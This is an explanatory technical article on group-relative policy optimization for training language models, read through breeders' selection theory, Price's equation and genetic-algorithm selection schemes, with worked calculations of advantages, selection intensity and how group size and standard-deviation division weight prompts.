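# Small Groups in Group-Relative Policy Optimization: Predictions from Selection Theory and Results from Training Runs

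## How GRPO scores answers and how breeders predict selection

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training large language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a grader gives each one a numerical reward. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. According to *OR Else* (2026), it later used group-relative training at larger scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Practitioners now choose among several named versions, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents as GRPO with one or two terms changed.

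Plant and animal breeders have worked on a similar problem for about a century. They measure a limited number of candidates imperfectly, breed from the better ones, and want to predict how much the next generation will improve. Their theory, quantitative genetics, needs very little knowledge of the genes involved, which makes it attractive for neural networks, where nobody can read off which parameters produce which answer. Computer scientists have borrowed from it before. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* credits Mühlenbein and Mahnig with using the breeders' central equation to analyse genetic algorithms, which are programs that improve candidate solutions by mutation and recombination. The same review calls it surprising that so few results have crossed between the two fields.

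### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. A GRPO step starts by sampling G answers, or rollouts, to each prompt, where G is the group size. DeepSeek's first published run used a group size of 64. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 and 16 as the usual sizes.

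Next comes the reward. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0. Where no such check exists, a reward model, itself a neural network trained on human preferences, returns a score. GRPO then converts the rewards r₁ to r_G into advantages, the signed weights that decide which answers gain probability and which lose it:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

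Statisticians know this quantity as a z-score, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes GRPO's advantage as exactly that, computed separately for each prompt.

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Apart from rounding, the four advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

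Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G, which confuses people comparing implementations. In this example, that gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on, along with group size and reward diversity. For a fixed group size, the choice only rescales every advantage by the same factor, about 15% at G = 4 and under 1% at G = 64. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, because a group whose rewards are all equal has a standard deviation of zero. Every advantage in such a silent group is zero.

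Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. For each token, the algorithm computes the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more likely and multiplies it by the advantage. It averages the results over the tokens of each answer, the answers in each group and the prompts in the batch, then moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. Implementations usually add clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its value under the model that wrote the answer, and can also penalize the model for moving away from a fixed reference copy.

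Clipping comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), GRPO's predecessor. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, and the critic is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO has no critic. It instead compares each answer's reward with the mean for a group of answers to the same prompt, which is why it needs the group and some extra sampling.

### Two relatives that skip the division

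Subtracting the mean is uncontroversial. The division has critics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", whose advantage is simply

rᵢ − group mean

In the group of four, this gives +0.75 and −0.25. They objected that dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation gives some prompts more weight than others, which changes the training objective.

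Liu and colleagues also removed the division by answer length. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives. Correct answers likewise gain more per token when they are short. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum permitted length. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO as published therefore changes two things, and a difference between the runs may not come from the standard deviation.

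The other relative is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). Kool and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) revived it for training language models on human preferences. In RLOO, an answer's advantage is rᵢ − bᵢ, where rᵢ is its reward and bᵢ is the mean reward of the *other* answers in its group. In the example, the correct answer is compared with three zeros, so its advantage is 1 − 0 = +1. Each wrong answer is compared with a one and two zeros, so its advantage is 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33.

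Why leave the answer's own reward out? The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the reason: a baseline that does not depend on the answer under evaluation keeps the update unbiased, meaning that on average it points exactly where expected reward rises fastest. The ordinary group mean breaks this rule, since a good answer raises the bar against which the algorithm measures it. The damage turns out to be trivial. The rewards in a group sum to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so the group mean is that sum divided by G, and

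rᵢ − group mean = ((G − 1) / G) × (rᵢ − bᵢ)

Liu and colleagues prove this identity, as do Bay and Yearick. With four answers, the factor is 3/4, which turns +1 into +0.75 and −0.33 into −0.25.

| Answer | Reward | GRPO (standardized) | Dr. GRPO (mean-centred) | RLOO (leave-one-out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

When G is fixed, a higher learning rate makes up for the factor, and Dr. GRPO and RLOO then weight their answers identically. The factor matters a little when the group size varies at a constant learning rate, because the mean-centred advantage is half the leave-one-out advantage at G = 2 and 98% of it at G = 64. No constant converts either of them to the standardized advantage, because the standard deviation differs from group to group.

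### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a very short formula:

R = h² × S

The selection differential S is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population before selection. The response R is the change in the population's mean from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the fraction of the parents' superiority that reaches their offspring. It is less than one because measured performance also reflects things an animal cannot pass on, such as a good pasture or a lucky year. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* traces elements of the equation to Pearson in 1903 and its popularity to Lush in 1937.

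The chapter works through a trait with heritability 0.3 and a population mean of 30. A breeder picks five parents that measure 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32. Their mean is 37, so S = 7, the predicted response is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, and the offspring should average 32.1. If the five leave 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5 offspring respectively, so that the best parents are the least fertile, the parental mean weighted by offspring drops to 34.7, S falls to 4.7, and the response is only 1.41. The response depends on how heavily each candidate contributes to the next generation, and in GRPO the advantages do that weighting.

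Breeders often divide S by the standard deviation of the trait to get the selection intensity, which lets them compare the strength of selection between herds that vary by different amounts. GRPO similarly divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The breeder's equation assumes that the offspring's expected performance increases linearly with their parents' and that the mean doesn't change without selection. Even when both assumptions hold, *Short-term Changes in the Mean* treats the equation as reliable only over the first few generations, because selection gradually changes the variation it acts on. A GRPO run can take hundreds of steps or more, so at best the equation describes one step at a time, with new values of h² and S for each.

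### Price's equation

Behind the breeder's equation stands a more general statement, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Give each parent a trait value z and a fitness w, where w is the parent's share of the offspring population divided by its share of the parental one. Fitness defined in this way is never negative, and it averages exactly one. Let Δz be the difference between a parent's trait and that of its own offspring. The mean among the offspring is then the average of w × (z + Δz). Subtracting the old mean, and using the fact that w averages one, leaves

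change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection, because a trait spreads to the extent that its bearers leave more offspring. The remaining term, which biologists call transmission, covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring. The covariance is also the breeders' selection differential, so the breeder's equation is Price's equation plus the assumption that transmission preserves a fraction h² of that differential.

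The standard objection to Price's equation is that it holds for any population. Van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner concedes that the equation can't be used to forecast anything, but defends it as a definition of selection. Treating it as a definition seems right for GRPO too, because it identifies what a training step computes.

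If each answer's mean-centred advantage is multiplied by a numerical feature of that answer, the average of the products over the group is always exactly the covariance between reward and the feature, because the advantages sum to zero. For example, the feature could be 1 if the answer includes a check of its result by substitution and 0 if it does not. If the correct answer and one wrong answer in the group of four include such a check, the average is (0.75 − 0.25 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. The covariance is positive, so selection in this group favours checking, even though one of the two answers with a check is wrong.

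The feature can also be the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. The same average is then the Dr. GRPO update for that prompt, before clipping and up to a constant. A Dr. GRPO step is therefore the covariance between reward and parameter direction within one group. Apart from its length division, GRPO takes the same step divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. So far, the comparison with breeding follows from algebra.

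### Answers to one prompt as siblings

The rest of the comparison is interpretation. It pairs the terms as follows.

| Breeding | GRPO |
|---|---|
| Siblings in one family | The G answers to one prompt |
| Measured performance | Reward |
| Environment the siblings share | Difficulty of the prompt |
| Deviation from the family mean | Mean-centred advantage |
| Heritability | Share of reward variance that reflects true quality |
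| Next generation | The model after the update |

GRPO can be read as selection within families. An answer earns credit only by beating the other answers to the same problem, so it gains nothing from the problem being easy.

Maize breeders arrived at this device in 1961. Until then, selecting individual plants by yield had brought very little progress because differences in soil and other growing conditions masked the genetic differences. Stratified mass selection divided the field into blocks and compared each plant only with others in its block. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, it brought gains of about 4% a year. In the chapter's derivation, the covariance between a plant's deviation from the block mean and its genetic merit is multiplied by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of plants in a block. This is the same factor as GRPO's (G − 1)/G, and it has the same cause, since each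 plant's own yield is included in the block mean.

If half the prompts in a batch have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, differences between prompts account for 0.16 of the total reward variance of 0.25. If these prompts were blocks in a maize field, the chapter's formula would predict a response to selection 1.67 times as large with within-block comparison as without it, at equal selection intensity. In GRPO, comparing answers to the same prompt makes the update less noisy rather than increasing the response. Subtracting one fixed number from every reward in the batch, instead of each group's mean, would leave the average direction of the update unchanged but make it noisier.

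The comparison is weaker in two respects. Breeders who select only within families miss the genetic differences between families, whereas GRPO loses nothing comparable because the prompt is not part of what the model passes on. Variation within a family also behaves differently. Breeding theory uses the infinitesimal model, in which a trait depends on very many genes of tiny effect. Under this model, as Barton (2022) states in *The "New Synthesis"*, siblings vary in their heritable traits by an amount that does not depend on how good their parents were. Right-or-wrong rewards violate this badly, because the variation that selection depends on shrinks as the model masters a prompt. If p is the success rate on a prompt, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.0475 for one it solves 95% of the time.

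### Where the analogy breaks down

A selected bull passes on half his genes and a selected clone passes on its entire genome, but GRPO does not copy answers. It slightly changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, and the trainer can then discard all G answers. Making one good opening to a proof more likely will also make similar openings more likely elsewhere, including in answers to prompts outside the batch, whereas selection in one herd does not improve another. Breeders can often summarize the transmission term of Price's equation with a single heritability. In GRPO, that term depends on the learning rate and on how the network generalizes, so researchers have to find its value by training models and cannot get it from selection theory.

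A second difference is that each GRPO update pools many prompts, which reduces the effect of chance. A batch of 128 prompts with eight answers each averages over 1,024 answers, so a lucky guess can badly distort its own group of eight and still hardly change the total. If the groups' errors are independent, averaging over 128 groups shrinks the random error by a factor of about eleven. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the groups share, such as those from a grader that scores long answers too highly or a formula that overweights certain prompts at every step. Breeders' warnings about bad luck in small families should therefore apply less strongly to GRPO than the group size alone suggests, but their warnings about consistently selecting for the wrong thing still apply fully. Breeders make a related distinction when they measure random change by the effective population size of the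 whole herd, not the size of one family.

Unlike breeding, GRPO makes poor answers less likely as well as making good ones more likely. Fitness in Gardner's derivation cannot fall below zero, and a culled animal leaves no offspring. RAFT, which trains only on the best-ranked of several sampled answers, is closer to ordinary breeding. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO outperformed RAFT on every dataset and model they tried, which they attributed partly to RLOO's use of all the samples. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update on a prompt points from the average wrong answer toward the average correct one, so failures shape it as much as successes do. In a group with three correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer gets the largest weight in magnitude, −1.73.

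Multiplying each advantage by a small constant and adding one narrows this gap, because the results are never negative and average one, as fitnesses must. Price's equation then applies to the group, but only as a closed population, in which the sampled winners gain exactly the share that the sampled losers lose. When training lowers a language model's probability of giving a wrong answer, however, that probability can go to any other text the model can write, including wrong answers that have not yet been sampled.

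## How strongly a small group selects

Breeders can speed up progress by keeping fewer parents. A common method is truncation selection, in which they keep every candidate above a threshold. In an example from Walsh's *Short-Term Selection Response* (2023), a trait has a variance of 4, and keeping the top half of the population raises the parents' mean by 1.6, while keeping the top fifth raises it by 2.8. If the variance is 1, keeping the top fifth raises the mean by only 1.4. The standard deviations are 2 and 1, so in both populations the top fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. This number, called the selection intensity, depends only on the fraction kept if the trait is normally distributed.

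GRPO's selection pressure grows with group size at first but soon levels off, because GRPO doesn't pick out the best answer. If it did, the pressure would keep growing, as it does when a breeder becomes choosier, since being the best of 16 answers is harder than being the better of two.

### Truncation and tournament selection

For truncation selection on a normally distributed trait,

selection intensity = height of the standard normal curve at the threshold / fraction kept

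Walsh's table gives 0.80 for the top half, 1.76 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth.

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of candidates. With only a few, the best of them tend to be less exceptional, because a small sample rarely reaches far into the tail. Breeders often correct for this with an approximation that Burrows published in 1972. If i is the uncorrected intensity and the breeder keeps n of N candidates,

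corrected intensity = i − (N − n) / (2n(N + 1)i)

Burrows' correction has little effect in a large herd but a substantial one at the group sizes GRPO uses. In an example from *Selection Theory*, lecture slides from the University of New England in Australia, a breeder keeps ten animals out of 100, and the correction lowers the selection intensity from 1.755 to 1.730. For the single best of eight candidates, it lowers the intensity from 1.65 to 1.41.

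The exact value is 1.42. Breeders can now compute such values directly, as Okoye, Frisch and Herzog (2026), in *Optimization of family sizes in sets of crosses*, do for families of barley by numerical integration. The same calculation gives the intensity of tournament selection, a standard method in genetic algorithms. The program draws n candidates at random, copies the best one into the pool of parents, and repeats this until the pool is full. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, gives the intensity as the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

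expected best of n = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z, so Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all fall below z. The integral is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4, 1.42 for n = 8 and 1.77 for n = 16. It grows without limit as n increases, but more and more slowly, and is 2.34 at n = 64.

Cantú-Paz tested intensity calculations on a toy problem in which a genetic algorithm has to turn a random string of 500 bits into all ones. The number of generations this takes is roughly (π/2) × √500 divided by the intensity, or about 62 with tournaments of two and 20 with 16. If GRPO worked like a tournament, raising the group size from 2 to 16 would make each step about three times as effective.

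### GRPO weights every answer in proportion to its score

GRPO weights each answer in proportion to its distance from the group mean, whereas a tournament selects only the winner and ignores its margin of victory. Suppose a reward model scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the standardized advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The third answer has no effect, although it scored higher than two others, and the worst answer's weight is about two-thirds the size of the best answer's.

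Genetic algorithms have used almost the same rule since the 1980s under the name of sigma scaling. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, describes a version in which a candidate one standard deviation above the population mean gets 1.5 expected offspring. In the notation of GRPO, that is

expected offspring = 1 + ½ × standardized advantage

Negative values became 0.1, so that even very poor candidates had some chance of reproducing. GRPO has no such floor.

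Sigma scaling was meant to keep selection pressure steady over a run. Mitchell explains that when candidates get offspring in proportion to their fitness, a few outstanding ones take over early, while fitness still varies widely. Later, when the candidates have become similar, selection barely distinguishes between them and progress nearly stops. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, likewise found that proportional selection without scaling maintained steady pressure less effectively than tournaments or ranking. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same effect as sigma scaling within a group. If all four scores in the example were a hundred times closer together, the advantages would not change.

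To compare GRPO with a tournament, one can calculate its selection differential, which is the covariance between advantage and reward, or simply the average of their product. Writing s for the group's standard deviation,

average of (advantage × reward) = average of ((rᵢ − group mean) × rᵢ) / s = s² / s = s

GRPO's selection differential is therefore the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example it is 1.87, whereas choosing the best of the four would give 6 − 3 = 3.

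On average, a small group's standard deviation is lower than the true one, meaning the standard deviation over all the answers the model could give to the prompt. The deviations are measured from the group's own mean, which always lies closer to the sampled rewards than the true mean does. For normally distributed rewards with true standard deviation σ, statisticians know the expected value exactly:

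expected s = σ × √(2/G) × Γ(G/2) / Γ((G − 1)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. At G = 4 the formula gives √0.5 × 1 / 0.886 = 0.80. For larger groups the result is close to 1 − 3/(4G). The table compares the two kinds of selection in units of σ.

| Group size | Best of the group | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.95 |
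| 64 | 2.34 | 0.99 |

The two columns agree at a group size of two because the two methods are then the same. With two answers, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however far apart the rewards are, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). Adding one to each advantage gives 2 and 0, the offspring numbers in a tournament of two.

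The methods diverge as groups grow. Going from 8 answers to 64 raises the intensity of best-of-n selection by 65%, but GRPO's by only about 9%. With mean-centred advantages, the selection differential is s², whose expected value is (G − 1)/G times the true variance, so it also levels off. With leave-one-out advantages, the expected value equals the true variance at every group size, so a larger group adds no selection pressure. In every version, though, a larger group gives a more reliable estimate of the direction in which to move the model.

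GRPO can still select strongly, because the trainer can take larger steps. A tournament's selection intensity grows with its size because its weights become more uneven. In a tournament of 16, the winner's weight is 15 above the average of one and each loser's is 1 below, which gives a root mean square of √15, or 3.87. GRPO's advantages have a root mean square of exactly 1 at every group size. Scaled down to match, the tournament's intensity of 1.77 becomes 0.46, about half of GRPO's 0.95. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, weights linear in reward, like GRPO's, produce the largest selection differential within a group of any weights that sum to zero and have the same root mean square.

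The smooth levelling-off also assumes that an answer's reward does not depend on the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies rewards that do, such as a bonus for giving a different answer from the others. In its calculations, the division changed the mix of answers on which training settles by up to 0.19 in probability, and the shift rose and fell as the group grew. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the predicted values at group sizes of four and eight.

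### Right-or-wrong rewards

Rewards of 0 and 1 are nothing like a normal distribution. The selection differential is still the group's standard deviation, because the derivation above holds for any rewards. If k of the G answers are correct, the group mean is k/G and

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

Dividing each deviation from the mean by s gives the two possible advantages, which *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives:

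correct answer: +√((G − k)/k)
wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k))

Bay and Yearick use these to work out the whole update for one prompt. Let u be the average, over the correct answers, of the parameter direction that makes an answer more likely, and let v be the same average over the wrong answers. The group contains k correct answers and G − k wrong ones, so

update = (1/G) × [k × √((G − k)/k) × u − (G − k) × √(k/(G − k)) × v]

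Both coefficients simplify to √(k(G − k)), which leaves

update = s × (u − v)

They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The multiplier s determines how much of the contrast u − v the model receives. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its multiplier is s². In a group of eight, s is 0.5 when four answers are correct and 0.33 when only one is. The multiplier for a group with one success is therefore 66% as large as for an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% as large under Dr. GRPO.

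Bay and Yearick also describe s as the length of the update, but this is true only in their simplest model, where each prompt has a single parameter and u − v always equals 1. In a real network, the length of the contrast u − v varies and tends to be greater in lopsided groups, where one side is the average of very few answers. If the directions for different answers were all equally long and at right angles to one another, the longer contrast would exactly offset the smaller s, and every mixed group would produce an update of the same length. A group with one success in eight would then move the model as far as an evenly split group, but more of the movement would be noise.

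Averaging the identity over many groups gives the expected update. Once the number of correct answers in a group is known, each correct answer is a random draw from the model's correct answers, and each wrong answer is a random draw from its wrong answers. The expected contrast is therefore the same whether the group has one correct answer or seven, so the expected update is that contrast multiplied by the expected value of s. This holds for a model with any number of parameters, but only for the first update after sampling, and only without clipping or a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

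### How large a group a hard prompt needs

As the group grows, the expected value of s approaches the true standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Bay and Yearick ask how large a group has to be to get within a chosen distance of that limit. The value of s depends on the observed fraction of correct answers, which varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/G. The curve √(x(1 − x)) bends downward, so this variation lowers the average of s. Expanding the curve to second order around p gives

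expected s ≈ √(p(1 − p)) × (1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)))

To keep the shortfall to at most a fraction ε, a group needs at least about 1/(8εp(1 − p)) answers, where p is the success rate. For a 5% shortfall, that is 10 answers at a success rate of 0.5 and 53 at 0.05. The approximation underestimates the shortfall at success rates near 0 or 1, where many groups contain only wrong or only correct answers. Summing over every possible number of correct answers gives exact figures.

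| Success rate | Share of the large-group update at G = 8 | G needed for 95% | G needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 11 | 51 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 70% | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 54% | 69 | 273 |

Bay and Yearick conclude that a single group size for all prompts gives too many responses to prompts of medium difficulty and too few to very hard and very easy ones. This assumes that the large-group update is the target, but their law doesn't show that getting closer to that update makes a better model. Small-group updates fall short of the large-group update by different amounts for different prompts, so the group size changes how much prompts count relative to one another. If the shortfall were the same for all prompts, a higher learning rate would make up for it.

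In the large-group limit, a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 has 44% of the multiplier of a prompt with a success rate of 0.5. This falls to 25% at G = 8 and 19% at G = 2, the same as in Dr. GRPO. They match at G = 2 because a mixed group of two always has one right and one wrong answer, so its standard deviation is always 0.5 and GRPO only doubles every mean-centred advantage. Small groups weaken the extra emphasis that dividing by the standard deviation puts on hard and easy prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO still maximizes an increasing function of each prompt's success rate at every group size, though the function's shape depends on the group size.

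*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommendation lists, bounds the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, the result stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant, because the standard deviation of a group containing both rewards can only range from 0.33 to 0.5. In groups of 64, the standard deviation can be as low as 0.124, which raises the factor to 4.0.

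### A lone success

The smallest standard deviations belong to groups with one success or one failure. When k = 1, the advantage of the correct answer is

√((G − 1)/1) = √(G − 1)

Whatever the rewards, no answer in a group of G answers can have an advantage above √(G − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four, 2.65 in a group of eight, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64. The squares of the advantages in a group always sum to G. If one advantage is a, the others must sum to −a, so their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). Hence a² + a²/(G − 1) can't exceed G, so a can't exceed √(G − 1).

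Larger groups therefore weight rare successes more heavily, at least when the total number of rollouts is fixed. With 1,024 rollouts per step, a trainer can form 128 groups of eight or 16 groups of 64. The update averages over 1,024 answers either way, but a lone success has three times as much weight in a group of 64 as in a group of eight. If the trainer instead fixes the number of prompts and makes the groups larger, each answer becomes a smaller part of the average. The contribution of a lone success is √(G − 1)/G, which falls from 0.33 at G = 8 to 0.12 at G = 64. The expected update still grows, because more of the groups contain a success.

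Without division by the standard deviation, a lone success never gets an advantage above 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* calculates that removing this division shrinks the advantage by a factor of nearly three in a group of eight and about ten in groups of 64 to 128. It also calculates that Dr. GRPO's other change, to the length division, increases the loss by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 30,000. The same learning rate can therefore produce very different step sizes in GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

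A lone success gets the same advantage however small its reward is. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers a reward equal to the share of 40 people who named the recommended item. If one list in a group of eight earns 1/40 and the rest earn nothing, its advantage is √7, just as if all 40 people had named it. One training run with this reward and per-group division diverged after about 850 steps. In another run, which used a different model and a length control, the same reward did as well as a 0-or-1 reward, so the paper treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case. The researchers still chose the 0-or-1 reward because it limits how much the division can amplify.

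On very hard prompts, the largest advantage a correct answer can get in a group of G, √(G − 1), is smaller than the one it would get in a very large group. The large-group advantage is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 0.05 this is 4.36, while the maximum in a group of eight is 2.65. Whenever the success rate is below 1/G, no correct answer can reach its large-group advantage. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves more broadly that, in groups with both right and wrong answers, correct answers get a smaller average advantage than the large-group value on any prompt with a success rate below 0.5. On sufficiently easy prompts, their average advantage is larger than the large-group value. As the success rate approaches 1, the large-group advantage of a correct answer shrinks to zero, but in a group of eight with one failure, each correct answer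 still gets 1/√7, or 0.38.

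## What the division by the standard deviation makes training aim for

When a candidate's score varies from one test to the next, the candidate with the highest average may not be the one with the highest median or the one with the best chance of an outstanding score. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) showed that an evolutionary algorithm's selection rule determines which of these candidates takes over the population. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is part of its selection rule, and with some kinds of reward the division changes which answers training favors.

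### Three thresholds in a dice game

Goschin and his co-authors analysed an infinite population of a few fixed types, without mutation or recombination. Each individual's score is a random draw from its type's distribution. Under proportional selection, individuals leave offspring in proportion to their scores, so each generation multiplies a type's share by its mean score divided by the population's mean score. The type with the highest mean therefore outgrows the others.

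If truncation selection keeps the top tenth, a type becomes more common when more than a tenth of its individuals score above the cutoff. The cutoff rises every generation until only one type still has that large a share above it. The winner is the type with the highest 90th percentile or, if the rule keeps the top half, the highest median. In a tournament of two, only the probability of beating the opponent matters. There may then be no overall winner, because type A can usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A.

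To test this, Goschin and colleagues invented a game called Die4. The player rolls a die repeatedly, adding up the results, and stops once the total reaches a chosen threshold. A roll of 4 ends the game with a score of zero. They ran populations of 100 players with thresholds of 10, 16 and 22 for 1,000 generations, 20 times for each selection rule.

| Threshold | Chance of reaching it | Rule that favoured it |
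|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | Truncation, keeping the top half |
| 16 | 40% | Proportional selection |
| 22 | 29% | Truncation, keeping the top tenth |

A threshold of 10 has the highest median because it is the only one of the three that scores above zero in more than half of games. Another roll adds 17/6 points on average but has a one-in-six chance of losing the whole score, so rolling again raises the mean only while the score is below 17. A threshold of 16 is therefore nearly ideal for the mean. A threshold of 22 usually scores zero, but it scores at least 22 in 29% of games, which the other two thresholds can never do.

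Tournaments of two produced no stable winner. If ties count as half a win, 16 beats 10 in 53.5% of games, 10 beats 22 in 54.8%, and 22 beats 16 in 50.4%. The populations tended towards 16, but the shares kept fluctuating, and in the infinite-population model they cycle.

Mean-centred GRPO behaves like proportional selection because its weights are linear in the reward. Standardized advantages are linear in the reward only within a group, because the divisor, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, differs between groups.

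### How much each prompt counts

With rewards of 0 and 1, the selection rules in Die4 would not disagree about which strategy is better for any one prompt. A strategy that succeeds more often has a higher mean, wins more pairs and is at least as good at every quantile. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore only change how much one prompt counts relative to another, and can't make GRPO prefer a less successful strategy for a given prompt.

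In a very large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's success rate. Without the division, the average update is the gradient of p, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises p fastest. With it, the average update is

gradient of p / √(p(1 − p)) = gradient of 2 arcsin √p

The two sides are equal because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* derives this result, which Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising a success rate from 0.50 to 0.55 increases 2 arcsin √p by 0.10, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 increases it by 0.19. By symmetry, raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 also adds 0.19. Liu and colleagues objected to this difficulty bias when they proposed Dr. GRPO.

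Other training rules correspond to other functions of p. For very large groups, the table compares the value of a small gain in success rate on a hard or easy prompt with the value of the same gain at p = 0.5. Rejection sampling here means training on the average of only the correct answers.

| Training rule | Function of p | Value at p = 0.05 | Value at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred advantages | p | 1 | 1 |
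| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Division by the variance | log(p / (1 − p)) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 10 | 0.5 |

GRPO's distortion is the mildest of the three. Prompts of medium difficulty still get the largest updates, because the gradient of p is small when p is near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculated shares of the total update for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured on an 8-billion-parameter model. For very large groups, problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 get 24.7% of the update with division by the standard deviation and 13.9% without it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, these problems got 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

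Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on what the trainer wants. Statisticians have long used the arcsine function because it makes the sampling error of an observed proportion nearly the same at every value of p. This is convenient for analysing data, but it does not imply that a model should maximize the function. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* finds no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself, and points out that they all have the same optimum if the model is flexible enough to solve every prompt. The choice matters when prompts compete for the same parameters or when training stops early.

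The simulation by Bay and Yearick illustrates the second case. It tracked 6,000 prompts over 150 steps, and the quarter that started out hardest reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may arise only because the division speeds up training. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles each step at a given learning rate. Each prompt in the simulation also had its own parameter, so progress on one could not lower the success rate on another, as it can in a language model.

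### Groups of two and three remove the difficulty bias

The arcsine result describes very large groups. In pairs, where the division only doubles the mean-centred advantages, a correct answer gets +1 if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer gets −1 if its partner is right and 0 otherwise. In both cases,

expected advantage = reward − p

This is also the mean-centred advantage in an unlimited group, so training with pairs maximizes p itself. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) proved the equivalence in *It Takes Two* and used it to defend pairs, which kept about 98% of the performance of groups of 16 in their experiments. They leave open whether the factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)) in large groups is useful.

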